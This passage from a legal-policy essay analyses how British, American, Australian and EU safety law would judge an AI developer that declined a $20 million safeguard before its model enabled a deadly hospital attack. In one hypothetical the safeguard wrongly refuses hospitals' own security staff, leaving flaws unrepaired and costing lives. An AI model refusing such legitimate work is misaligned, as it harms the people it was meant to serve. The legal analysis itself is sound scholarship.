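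The risk of prison is a more difficult objection. It doesn't apply if the law punishes only companies, which can't be imprisoned. If the law also covers executives, as the 1974 Act does, prosecutors would have to prove the executive's own part in the offence, but the company's guilt could still rest on its failure to prove its defence. British courts accept this arrangement for sentences of up to two years. The traders' offence carried up to ten, so a long sentence doesn't automatically rule out a reverse burden. Still, a legislature that wanted to jail executives for ten years over an AI disaster would be safer making the prosecution prove everything against them.

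### Proving that nothing more was possible

The best objection to a reverse burden is that developers may be unable to meet it however careful they are. A company that installs bath valves can go through a short list of known precautions, but AI safety has many half-tested techniques and little agreement about how much each reduces risk.

Suppose researchers have published 25 techniques that a developer didn't use, and the developer can show a 95 per cent chance that each one was not reasonably practicable. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of the 25 was practicable is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28 per cent. The developer would fail to prove that it could not have done more, although it has a very good answer about every technique. Juries don't calculate like this, and the chances would not be wholly independent, but the example shows why a duty to rule out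 everything is much more demanding than a duty to answer one specific criticism.

British practice reduces the problem because prosecutors usually say what they think the defendant should have done, as they did with the valves in the nursing home. *Chargot* requires them to if nobody has been hurt. According to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd (t/a Contract Services) & Ors* (2008), the overriding test is whether the defendant had fair notice of the claim against it.

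A developer can also always delay the release, so "nothing more could be done" is almost never literally true. The developer's real argument would be that waiting, or doing more research, would have cost far too much for the safety gained. Whether this argument succeeds depends on how the law weighs cost against risk, but a company can at least support it with evidence.

A legislature could avoid most of the unfairness by copying the law of New South Wales as the High Court read it in *Kirk*. The regulator would have to name the precautions it thought were missing, and the developer would have to prove that they were not reasonably practicable. In the example, the developer would win on any one technique the regulator chose. This seems the best arrangement for the sample duty, provided the regulator can find out enough to name the right precautions. It would need the power to demand internal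 records, which is one reason the Senate's idea of letting an official request proof of reasonable steps is useful.

### Safety cases and test records

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British offshore oil operators have had to prepare them since the 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. A safety case for a frontier model might argue that the model can't give criminals much help, or that its safeguards would stop them from getting that help.

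A developer with a reverse burden would need such a document at trial. Lawyers judge its decisions after the disaster, when the danger looks obvious, and one solicitor told SHP after *Chargot* that hindsight puts businesses at a disadvantage. A dated document gives some protection because it shows what the developer knew and why it rejected each further precaution. In the hospital case, it should record the bad test results as well as the good ones, an estimate of how many attacks the $20 million safeguard would block, and who decided the safeguard was not worth the money.

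The same document could be used to convict the developer. If it showed that staff expected the safeguard to stop half of all attacks and that managers rejected it to protect a launch date, it would be very strong evidence for the prosecution. The burden of proof therefore affects what companies write down. A developer that must prove its defence will probably lose without records, but if prosecutors must prove their case, the developer has some reason to keep its doubts out of writing. Legislators who leave the burden on the state should require developers to make and keep these records.

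Courts also have to check whether a safety case is any good. A Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers that destroyed it. The EU's Court of Justice was similarly cautious in the Bulgarian case, and held that an expert's report can't automatically settle whether security was appropriate.

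Test logs would usually be more reliable evidence than an argument based on them. An outside expert could use the logs to check whether the testers tried hard to make the model misbehave and whether the summary left out the worst results. A developer's own experts could use them to rebut a claim that the tests were careless.

### The hospital case under each rule

Suppose the court has already found that the model posed a material risk, and the remaining issue is whether the developer should have bought the safeguard. The standards for this differ a little, since Canadian law requires reasonable care and American law requires feasible steps. If they were all the same, the outcome would depend on how likely the court thought it was that the developer should have done more:

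| Chance that the developer should have done more | Britain | Canada | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | Acquitted | Acquitted | Not liable | Acquitted |
| 50 per cent | Convicted | Convicted | Not liable | Acquitted |
| 60 per cent | Convicted | Convicted | Liable | Acquitted |
| Almost certain | Convicted | Convicted | Liable | Convicted |

The British and American rules give different answers only when the evidence is evenly balanced. The larger difference, between Australia and the others, affects every case in which the court thinks the developer was probably at fault but isn't sure. There could be many such cases, because experts would often disagree about how well an AI safeguard works.

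The table leaves out the dispute about whether there was a material risk at all, which might be the main issue at a trial over AI. If a British jury thought it 80 per cent likely that the model posed such a risk, it would have to acquit without reaching section 40. An American agency with the same evidence could prove the hazard. In some cases, then, making the sample duty civil would matter more than reversing the burden of proof. It would also weaken the objection about the presumption of innocence, although human rights courts sometimes treat very heavy fines as criminal punishment.

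In this case the missing precaution is easy to identify, because the developer worked out what the safeguard would cost and decided against it. An Australian prosecutor could name that safeguard in the charge, and an American agency could argue that $20 million was feasible for a company of that size. Both would still have to prove that the safeguard would have made a real difference, and the obvious place to start would be the developer's own estimate.

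If nobody at the company had ever proposed the safeguard, Australian and American officials would have to work out what the developer should have built, and then find experts to say that it would have worked. British prosecutors could start with the patients' deaths. They would still have to connect the deaths to a risk from the model, but the developer would then have to explain why it could not reasonably have done more.

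## Weighing risk against the cost of precautions

The developer in the hospital case would probably argue that the safeguard was not worth $20 million. Most safety laws allow this kind of argument, but they differ on how far the cost must exceed the benefit for it to succeed. British courts took their test from a claim that a coal miner's widow brought in the 1940s.

### The rock fall at Marine Colliery

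Joseph Edwards, a timberman at Marine Colliery in South Wales, was walking along an underground road when a large part of its side, which had a hidden defect, fell and killed him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. An owner that failed to do so was liable unless it proved that securing them had not been reasonably practicable.

In 1949 Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" was a narrower term than "physically possible". He weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". According to the case summary *Edwards v National Coal Board*, the owner had a defence if it could show a "gross disproportion" between the two, by which Asquith meant that the risk was "insignificant" compared with the sacrifice. Exall points out that the relevant time for this comparison is before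 the accident.

The Coal Board lost because it never did the computation. *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a summary by the legal charity CASCAIDr, explains that the Board's officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support this road, although more than half of the existing roads had artificial supports. The court also said that cost carries less weight as the risk grows, a passage Britain's pipeline operators quote in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020). A developer that had never thought about a safeguard would be in the Coal Board's position. The developer in the hospital case at least considered one, so the dispute would be over whether it weighed the risk against the cost correctly.

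Asquith did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. His two phrases even suggest different thresholds, because a precaution could cost grossly more than it is worth, say five times as much, without the risk being insignificant by comparison.

### Whether the Lords dropped "gross"

Five years later the House of Lords decided *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1954), a case about a miner killed when marl fell from the roof of a gypsum mine. The company's men had tested the roof by tapping it but had not propped it up. The marl fell because of slickenside, a smooth, slippery surface within the rock that tapping had not revealed.

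The company won. Lord Oaksey asked whether the time, trouble and expense of the precautions were disproportionate to the risk, and did not use the word "gross". Lord Reid thought that an employer must take any practicable precaution unless that would be unreasonable in all the circumstances, and that judges should not lightly find a precaution unreasonable when lives are at stake. In this mine the danger was very rare, and props would have been expensive and fallen far short of complete protection.

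The Lords decided the case without using the word "gross", but they did not overrule *Edwards*. Lord Reid's reluctance to excuse an employer also favors safety, though less explicitly than the *Edwards* test. Regulators and most judges kept using the gross disproportion test.

The strongest criticism came in 2011 in *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the industrial deafness case, where Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on words that require an employer simply to do what is reasonably practicable. This was one judge's remark about an older factory statute, and it did not end the test. But in November 2025 a government-appointed taskforce on nuclear regulation recommended new legislation to base the duty on what is proportionate to the risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) welcomed the idea, which closely followed a proposal from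 Burges Salmon, the law firm that published the article.

The UK government's response was more cautious. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and to keep the existing level of protection. It planned to finish by the end of 2026. By late September, some of the promised clarifications of risk were more than 90 days late, according to *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026). A legislature that copied the British phrase into an AI law now would be wise to define it in that law.

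### How regulators put numbers on it

Inspectors need a more definite test than weighing risk against cost. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three bands by yearly chance of death. A chance above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable. A chance below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable if the company has reduced them as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also regards an accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

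These limits mainly help inspectors decide where to look and how hard to press companies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (2025) explains that the legal duty to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) applies whatever the size of the risk, so a company can break the law by ignoring a cheap precaution against a small risk.

HSE compares lives with money by using a value for preventing a death. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, dealt with chemical plants and similar sites and put this value at about £1.65 million for 2008. Such figures measure the value of small changes in risk, not the worth of a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay £16.50 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay £1.65 million to prevent one expected death.

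The last step is to decide how many times the value of the benefit a company must be willing to spend on a precaution. Regulators call this number the disproportion factor. HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factor and that it has no formula of its own. Its rules of thumb go back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two if the risk was low and around ten if it was high. In its guidance on chemical plants, HSE added that the factor should be at least one for risks in the tolerable band, since a lower figure would be a bias against safety. Inspectors might raise it if there was a hospital nearby. For broadly acceptable risks, HSE assumed that a company following good practice had done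 enough, though the company should still consider obvious and cheap measures.

This is a thin basis for such important numbers. A judge could accept a factor of ten, choose a different one or refuse to use any. The regulators HSE and ONR do not let a calculation alone decide the matter. Both expect companies to start from established good practice, and neither lets a company use a cost calculation to avoid it.

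The regulators are clearer about which costs count. According to ONR, a company may include lost profit as well as the price of buying and installing a precaution, but it may not argue that it can't afford the precaution. Large and small companies have to meet the same standard.

### American, Australian and online versions

The best-known formula in American negligence law has no such bias towards safety. In 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the owner should have kept someone on board. He made liability depend on whether the burden of the precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L). If a precaution would reduce a risk without removing it, B is compared with the expected harm it would prevent. A company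 would therefore have to spend $1 million to prevent $1.1 million of expected harm, but not to prevent $900,000.

Hand himself put no figures on the barge case, and American trial judges rarely give juries the formula. They normally ask jurors whether the defendant was reasonably careful, so a jury can give more weight to safety than the formula does. English negligence law is similar. In *Morris v West Hartlepool Steam Navigation* (1956), a seaman's claim over an unguarded hatch, Lord Reid weighed the likelihood and seriousness of an accident against the difficulty and expense of the precaution, without requiring gross disproportion between them.

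OSHA, the American workplace regulator, has more freedom when it writes detailed standards. Cotton manufacturers challenged its limits on cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis, arguing that OSHA had to show that the benefits were worth the cost. The Supreme Court disagreed in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* in 1981, a year after the benzene decision. The statute required OSHA to protect workers from serious harm "to the extent feasible", and Justice William Brennan read "feasible" as capable of being done. In his view, Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

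Cost therefore matters under this test only if the industry could not afford it. Under the benzene decision, OSHA must first show that the risk is significant, but it can then require a precaution that costs far more than ten times its benefit. An industry with large profits has to do more than one close to bankruptcy, whereas British regulators would not accept an industry's finances as a reason to require more or less of it.

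Section 18 of Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act, which every Australian state and territory except Victoria has adopted, requires courts to weigh all relevant matters, including the likelihood of the harm, how bad it would be, what the company knew or ought to have known, and whether suitable precautions were available. The last factor listed is cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk". Gross disproportion is therefore one factor among several, whereas in Britain it is nearly the whole test. Most cases would probably come out the same way under either test, but the Australian list could help an AI developer if the missing safeguard was a technique that only a rival knew about.

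Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take "proportionate" measures against illegal content. Proportionality depends especially on the findings of the platform's latest risk assessment and on the provider's size and capacity. This standard does not favor safety as "gross disproportion" does. Adjusting the duty to the provider's size makes sense for a hobby forum with 200 members, but a small company with a dangerous AI model could do as much damage as a large one.

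### Is the safeguard worth $20 million?

The hospital case shows how much the choice of test matters. Suppose, for illustration, that without the safeguard there is a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that kills 100 people, and that the safeguard halves this chance. Expected deaths then fall from 1 a year to 0.5. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the safeguard is worth $5 million but costs four times as much.

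The Hand formula would not require the developer to buy it. A disproportion factor of ten would, because the developer would have to spend up to $50 million to prevent $5 million of harm. The answers change if the true chance of an attack is ten times higher or lower:

| Yearly chance of the attack | Expected deaths prevented | Value of preventing them | Hand formula | Factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
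| 1 in 10 | 5 | $50 million | Buy | Buy |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | $5 million | Don't buy | Buy |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | $0.5 million | Don't buy | Don't buy |

Under the Hand formula, the developer should buy the safeguard if the yearly chance of an attack is above 4 per cent. With a factor of ten, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent. If a court thought the public risk was low and used Locke's factor of two, the threshold would be 2 per cent, and the developer would be free to refuse the safeguard if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 100.

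The result also depends on the other inputs. With HSE's 2008 figure of £1.65 million, ten times the benefit is about £8 million, or roughly $11 million, so even the stricter test would not require the safeguard. Adjusting that figure for inflation would narrow the gap. The example also counts only deaths, whereas ONR says that companies should usually include clean-up costs and other economic harm outside the site. If the attack also did $3 billion of damage, the benefit would rise to $20 million and the two sides of the Hand formula would be equal. Finally, the example counts only one year of benefit. A safeguard that worked for four years would be worth about $20 million even without the economic damage, although a developer might replace the model before then.

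HSE's limits give contradictory results here. A 1 in 100 annual chance of an attack that kills 100 people is 50 times the limit for disasters, and HSE told inspectors of chemical plants that operators must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. But if the victims could be anyone in a country of 70 million people, the average person's risk of being killed is only 1 in 70 million a year, far inside the broadly acceptable band. The benzene decision raised the same problem. HSE's guidance for chemical plants recognized both kinds of risk, but said that its policy was not to enforce reductions where a risk exceeded only the disaster limit. A law on AI catastrophes would have to enforce reductions in those cases.

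A factor of ten allows for error in the estimate of risk, which will often come from a company that would rather not pay for the safeguard. If the developer put the chance at 1 in 100 and it was really 1 in 20, the safeguard would have been worth buying even under the Hand formula. An economist might still object that the factor wastes money, because the developer would be spending $20 million to prevent half a death, or $40 million per life, and a health service could save many more people for that. But if the developer kept the money, it would not go to a health service, and the patients get none of the developer's profit.

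### A probability that nobody can measure well

The result in the example depends mostly on the chance of an attack, which is the least certain of the numbers. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails by counting failures in thousands of similar valves, but nobody has a comparable record for attacks that a new AI model makes possible. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months and hardly changed their estimates. Cyberattacks on hospitals are easier to predict than extinction, but an eightfold disagreement about their likelihood would be enough to change the result in the table.

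A court could get different answers from the same experts, depending on how it combines their estimates. Suppose that three equally credible witnesses put the yearly chance of the attack at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The middle estimate is 1 per cent, but the average is 3.7 per cent because the highest estimate pulls it up. At 3.7 per cent the safeguard is worth $18.5 million, which almost satisfies even the Hand formula. The average is the better guide for a company deciding what to spend, since a one-third chance that the pessimist is right is a good reason to take precautions. Averaging also means that one alarmed expert can decide the case, so a judge would need to examine that expert's reasons with particular care.

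HSE expects companies to handle uncertainty with sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions to see whether the conclusion changes. This works when every plausible figure gives the same answer. In the hospital case the conclusion would change, so the developer could not rely on the calculation to show that it had done enough. For poorly understood hazards, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* recommends precaution if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if the likelihood is remote.

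The burden of proof matters again when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the sample duty, the developer would have to prove gross disproportion. If that meant a factor of ten, it would have to show that the yearly chance of harm was probably below 0.4 per cent. In an American negligence claim, the patients' families would have to show that the chance was probably above 4 per cent. If the experts could say only that it was between 0.1 and 10 per cent, whichever side had the burden would probably lose.

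Some of the uncertainty is easier to reduce. Testers can try known attack methods with and without the safeguard to get some evidence of whether it halves the chance of success. Criminals will adapt, so the figure will be too optimistic, but it is much better than a guess. A developer that had run such tests would have a stronger defence than one that had only asked its staff for an opinion.

Doing the calculation can also be dangerous before an American jury. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after a rear-end collision set fire to a Pinto, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. The trial judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. The appeals court upheld the reduced award in 1981 and criticized Ford for putting off cheap improvements after balancing lives against profits. British law expects risk to be weighed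 against cost, so an email that would look callous in California might help the defence in Britain, provided its figures were honest.

### Very large losses

Courts have long required more care when the harm would be worse. In 1951 the House of Lords held a London council liable for not giving goggles to a mechanic it knew had only one good eye. He was no more likely than his colleagues to have an accident, but an accident would leave him blind.

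This principle is harder to apply to catastrophes, because even a tiny chance of one can justify a large expense. If the attack in the example could kill a million people instead of 100, the Hand formula would require the safeguard at a yearly chance of 1 in 250,000. A factor of ten would lower the threshold to 1 in 2.5 million. No expert can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented attack is 1 in 250,000 or 1 in 25 million. The calculation would then justify almost any $20 million safeguard against almost any story about mass death, and the real dispute would be over whether the danger was fanciful.

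Regulators have also disagreed about whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. HSE's limit for disasters suggests that it is. But in its guidance on chemical plants, HSE told inspectors to rely mainly on the expected number of deaths, because research had questioned giving extra weight to large accidents. Expected deaths are the simpler measure and already give large disasters a lot of weight. But they leave out the losses that matter most in an extreme case, such as the collapse of a country's hospitals or government, and a drafter who cared about those losses would have to mention them.

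### Delay as a cost

A developer that has already installed every available safeguard can still reduce the risk by waiting. In 1953 the House of Lords considered an early version of this argument in *Latimer v AEC*. Rain had flooded a factory and left an oily film on the floor. The company spread all the sawdust it had, but there wasn't enough to cover the whole floor, and a milling machine operator slipped and was hurt. The trial judge thought the company should have shut the affected part of the factory. The Lords disagreed. Lord Porter said a court had to consider how serious it would be to close the works and send the night shift home, and how important the work was.

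*Latimer* was a negligence claim, but British safety regulators also count the cost of delay. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) lets a power station's owner include profit lost during a shutdown in the cost of a safety improvement, but only the extra loss that the improvement causes. If the station was going to close for maintenance anyway, the owner can't count the whole closure.

Suppose that two more months of testing would halve the risk from a model that earns $300 million a month in profit. Most customers would wait or use an older model, but a third of the profit would be lost for good, so the delay would cost $200 million. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 100, the testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm, and a rule requiring precautions that cost up to ten times the harm they prevent would not require the delay. If the chance is 1 in 10, the testing would prevent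 $50 million of expected harm, and the same rule would require it. The gross disproportion test is therefore much more likely to require companies to buy safeguards than to delay a release, unless the danger is large.

This gives the most profitable developers the best excuse for not delaying. That is odd, since they can also best afford to delay, but a court applying ONR's approach would have to accept it. A developer might add that if it delayed, a rival would release a similar model first. It could count the customers it lost to that rival as lost profit, but it could not count the harm the rival's model might do, because ONR excludes risks that are outside a company's undertaking and beyond its influence.

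### The benefits of a model that stays unreleased

Withholding a model also deprives people other than its developer and potential victims of benefits. Doctors might have used it to catch missed diagnoses, and hospitals to find flaws in their software. The developer's lost profit reflects some of this loss, but not what customers would have gained beyond the price they paid.

ONR does not count such benefits. Its guide lists national defence, cutting carbon emissions and "keeping the lights on" as matters that it has no legal authority to weigh. The government plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth. In a 2026 paper, it complains that caution has made nuclear companies pay for upgrades with no health benefit, and argues that "delay has a cost". It cites ONR's target for the public's radiation dose, which is less than a hundredth of what the average person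 in Britain receives each year from all sources. The government is not a neutral judge, because it wants more nuclear power stations, but a regulator that can never count a technology's benefits will sometimes block things that would have saved lives.

AI developers would want the same change. They already have one way to make the argument under the current approach, because ONR expects companies to consider whether a precaution creates new risks. Suppose the $20 million safeguard also refuses requests from the hospitals' own security staff, and that unrepaired flaws then lead to 0.2 expected deaths a year. The safeguard would still prevent 0.3 deaths overall, worth $3 million, and under a factor of ten the developer would still have to adopt it. If the refusals led to 0.4 deaths, the net benefit would be $1 million and the developer could leave the safeguard out. The developer would need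 evidence that security staff depended on the model, and it might have to explain why it could not give them separate access.

English negligence law is more open to considering wider benefits. In 1954 the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a fireman who was hurt when a heavy jack slid in a lorry unsuited to carrying it, on the way to free a trapped woman. Lord Justice Denning thought that saving a life justified a risk that making a profit would not. The Compensation Act 2006 also lets courts in England and Wales consider whether requiring a precaution might prevent a "desirable activity". A developer could rely on this if the patients' families sued it, though most releases have a commercial purpose too. The argument would be stronger for a model built to find new antibiotics than for one that writes advertisements.

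## When following good practice is enough

The developer in the hospital case could try to avoid the argument about probabilities by showing that it followed good practice. Lawyers use this term for the precautions set out in codes and standards or generally adopted by competent firms. Courts have sometimes excused a company because it followed an official code, but they have also sometimes decided that a whole trade was careless.

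### The noise code

Stephanie Baker started work in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory in 1971, when she was 15. Over the next 18 years she lost a little of her hearing, although the noise around her averaged about 85 decibels over the working day, below the limit of 90 decibels for an eight-hour day that the Department of Employment set in a 1972 code of practice. Every extra 3 decibels doubles the energy of a sound, so noise at the limit carried about three times as much energy as the noise in her factory.

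The trial judge, Judge Inglis, valued Baker's injury at £5,000 but dismissed her claim because her employer had kept to the code. The Court of Appeal disagreed, but the UK Supreme Court restored Judge Inglis's decision by three votes to two in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011).

Her employer could not claim the danger was unforeseeable. The code itself warned that its limit would not remove all risk, because some people's ears are much more sensitive than others'. The issue was whether a careful employer could know that and still take no action when noise was below 90 decibels.

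The judges worked from two older rulings. In 1968 Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer may follow a general practice with a long record of safety, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. The employer must also keep reasonably up to date, and may have to take more precautions than usual if it knows more than most about a risk. Mr Justice Mustill later applied this to deafness among shipyard workers, which the industry had long regarded as part of the job. He said courts should be reluctant to blame an employer "for not ploughing a lone furrow", and he held the shipyards liable only from 1963, when the government published a guide to noise at work.

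Plenty of evidence indicated that 90 decibels was the accepted standard. Two independent engineers testified that industry had worked to that figure. Factory inspectors concentrated on the many workplaces that exceeded it, and the government used the same figure in its 1974 regulations for woodworking and tractor cabs. An official committee admitted in 1975 that 90 decibels was "by no means ideal" but thought it the most practicable standard while resources were limited.

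Lord Mance, who wrote the leading judgment, added that the statistics showed no better limit than the code's. According to the published tables, 40 years of work at 84, 85 or 86 decibels raised a 60-year-old's risk of a certain degree of hearing loss by about 4, 5 or 6 per cent respectively. The risk rose smoothly with the noise, so a judge who rejected the code's figure would have had to choose another with no clear threshold in the data.

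The majority held that average employers could rely on the code until a government consultation in 1987 and 1988 made the terms of a new European directive generally known. The directive required employers to offer ear protectors above 85 decibels. Employers then had two years to act, so they became liable on 1 January 1990, the same day new regulations began requiring the protectors.

Baker had also sued under a 1961 statute that required workplaces to be safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal thought this duty was stricter than negligence and set the date at January 1978, because a British Standard of 1976 had given employers a way to estimate the risk. The UK Supreme Court majority replied that what counts as safe depends on the knowledge and standards of the time. According to the court's summary, judges can also consider those standards when deciding what was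 reasonably practicable. This matters for the sample duty, which uses the same phrase.

Lord Kerr and Lord Clarke dissented. They thought that by 1976 employers should have known that noise below 90 decibels would damage some workers' hearing, and that they could have provided ear protection without inordinate cost. Evidence from one of the engineers, Mr Bramer, supports their view. He agreed that he had advised employers on how to comply with the code, not on how to avoid foreseeable risks to their workers. None of the employers had asked which of their workers were in danger.

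The dissent is persuasive about ear protectors, which were cheap. The majority had a better argument about predictability, since an employer that followed clear official advice could hardly have predicted that a court would condemn it 30 years later. Stephanie Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, concluded that the ruling effectively ended claims over noise between 85 and 90 decibels from 1978 to 1990. This slightly overstates the ruling's effect, because two larger firms were liable from 1985.

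### The firms that knew more

Those firms were Pretty Polly and Meridian, which belonged to the textile group Courtaulds. Judge Inglis found that by early 1983 their managers understood the risk below 90 decibels well enough that they should have started to act. Courtaulds had opposed an early draft of the directive because of the cost, not because it thought the risk was minimal. The judge allowed both firms two years to introduce protection. He admitted that it was "not attractive" for companies with safety departments and medical officers to be worse off than ignorant ones, but thought this followed from a test that depends on what each employer understood.

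Lord Mance disagreed. He accepted that a firm should do more if its research turns up new facts. But in his view these firms had read the same published material as everyone else and only formed a stricter opinion of it, so the judge was blaming them for starting to do more than others and then not doing enough. Lord Dyson did not share this view, so it lacked a majority and the earlier date stood. According to the Law Gazette's *Health and safety at work*, it was enough that larger employers had realized the limit was no longer acceptable.

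On either view, finding a dangerous ability in its own model would count against a developer, because a test result is a new fact. The views differ over a developer whose staff think the whole industry takes too many risks. Lord Mance would probably treat that belief as an opinion. On the view that prevailed, it could be a reason to hold that developer to a higher standard than its rivals.

### Trades that lagged behind

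In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have sent the tugs into shelter, but neither had a working receiver. The tugs' owner pointed out that only one towing line generally supplied them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but said that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains the ruling as a comparison between the price of a radio and the value of the lost cargo.

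The tug owners' custom was much weaker evidence than the noise code. A government department published the noise limit after years of research, and officials openly explained why they did not set it lower. Nobody seems to have decided that tugs were better off without radios. A custom deserves respect when the people who formed it weighed the risk, particularly if they had no financial reason to ignore it.

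English courts give more weight to common practice when the defendant is a professional. In 1954 a hospital gave John Bolam electroconvulsive treatment for depression without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors always used relaxants, but others avoided them because the drugs carried a small risk of death. At the trial in 1957, the jury found for the hospital after the judge told them that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, even if other doctors disagree.

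The House of Lords qualified the *Bolam* test in 1997. A two-year-old, Patrick Bolitho, had suffered brain damage after a hospital doctor failed to attend to his breathing difficulties, and experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor would have put a tube into his windpipe. The hospital won, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, and that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. He expected judges to reject medical opinion only rarely.

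Courts may be readier in other professions to find that someone who followed common practice was negligent. In a Hong Kong case of the 1980s, solicitors handed over a client's money on another solicitor's promise to deliver the property's documents, as almost every firm in Hong Kong did. The other solicitor ran off with the money. The Privy Council, the colony's final court, held the client's solicitors negligent because they could easily have avoided the risk.

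A developer charged over the hospital attack might call respected researchers who thought the extra safeguard unnecessary. *Bolam* would give that argument some force in a negligence claim. But the doctors in *Bolam* had to weigh two dangers to the same patient, while the developer weighed $20 million of its own money against a danger to strangers. Many of the people who know most about frontier models also work for, or own shares in, the companies that build them. Under *Bolitho*, the judge could ask whether the researchers had actually compared what the safeguard cost with how many attacks it would stop.

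### What an official code does in law

The 1972 noise code was only evidence of what a careful employer would do. Legislators have since given some official codes a more definite legal effect.

Section 17 of the 1974 Act covers codes that HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, has approved. Breaking an approved code is not itself an offence. But if a company on trial did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must treat that point as proved against it, unless the company complied with the law in some other way. HSE tells companies that following an approved code is enough for the matters it covers, but the Act does not make this a defence.

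Section 49 of the Online Safety Act protects companies more. If a platform takes the measures the regulator's code recommends for a duty, the law treats it as complying with that duty. It can choose other measures, but then it has to show that they are good enough.

The EU's AI Act gives partial protection to developers that follow good practice. A developer may rely on the official code of practice to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until the EU publishes a formal technical standard, but under the code's terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Complying with the standard will create a presumption that the developer has met the obligations it covers. A developer that does not follow the code must show the European Commission another adequate means of compliance. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out in 2025.

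| | If the company follows the code | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 noise code | Good evidence of reasonable care | Evidence of negligence |
| Section 17 of the 1974 Act | Good evidence, but no guaranteed defence | The point counts as proved unless the company complied another way |
| Section 49 of the Online Safety Act | The law treats it as complying | It must justify its own measures |
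| Article 55 of the EU AI Act | It can use the code to show compliance, but not conclusively | It must show other adequate means |

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 suits AI better than the Online Safety Act. If the law guarantees that following a code is enough, as the Online Safety Act does, a developer has no legal reason to guard against a danger that the code's drafters missed. Section 17 of the 1974 Act gives no such guarantee, but companies can still learn from the codes what officials expect, and the regulator's assurance will normally protect a company that had no reason to think the code was inadequate.

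Codes also go out of date. The Robens committee liked them partly because officials could revise them quickly, yet the noise code stayed in force for 17 years. Its age did little to weaken the employers' defence in *Baker*, because both sides agreed that knowledge of the risk had hardly changed. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. A developer that followed a three-year-old AI code exactly would have trouble showing that it had kept up to date.

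### An industry of a few firms

Thousands of British employers followed a noise limit that none of them had written, but each of the few frontier developers writes its own safety framework. Even the EU code largely lets developers define how much risk is acceptable. If a court treated these frameworks as good practice, the companies would be setting their own legal standard, which Hand said a trade may never do.

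Outside standards help only partly. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework already carry some legal force, because American courts consider standards when they decide what was reasonable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites the international standard ISO 42001 as an influence. But these standards mostly cover how to manage risk, and following a good procedure doesn't show that a particular model was safe enough to release.

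Custom can form quickly in an industry with so few firms. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to using embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI started a similar scheme with four outside organizations on 16 November, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If other developers followed, a court might soon regard a company without such evaluators as the exception. But every developer might also skip a precaution because its rivals did, and their agreement would then be weak evidence that the precaution was unnecessary.

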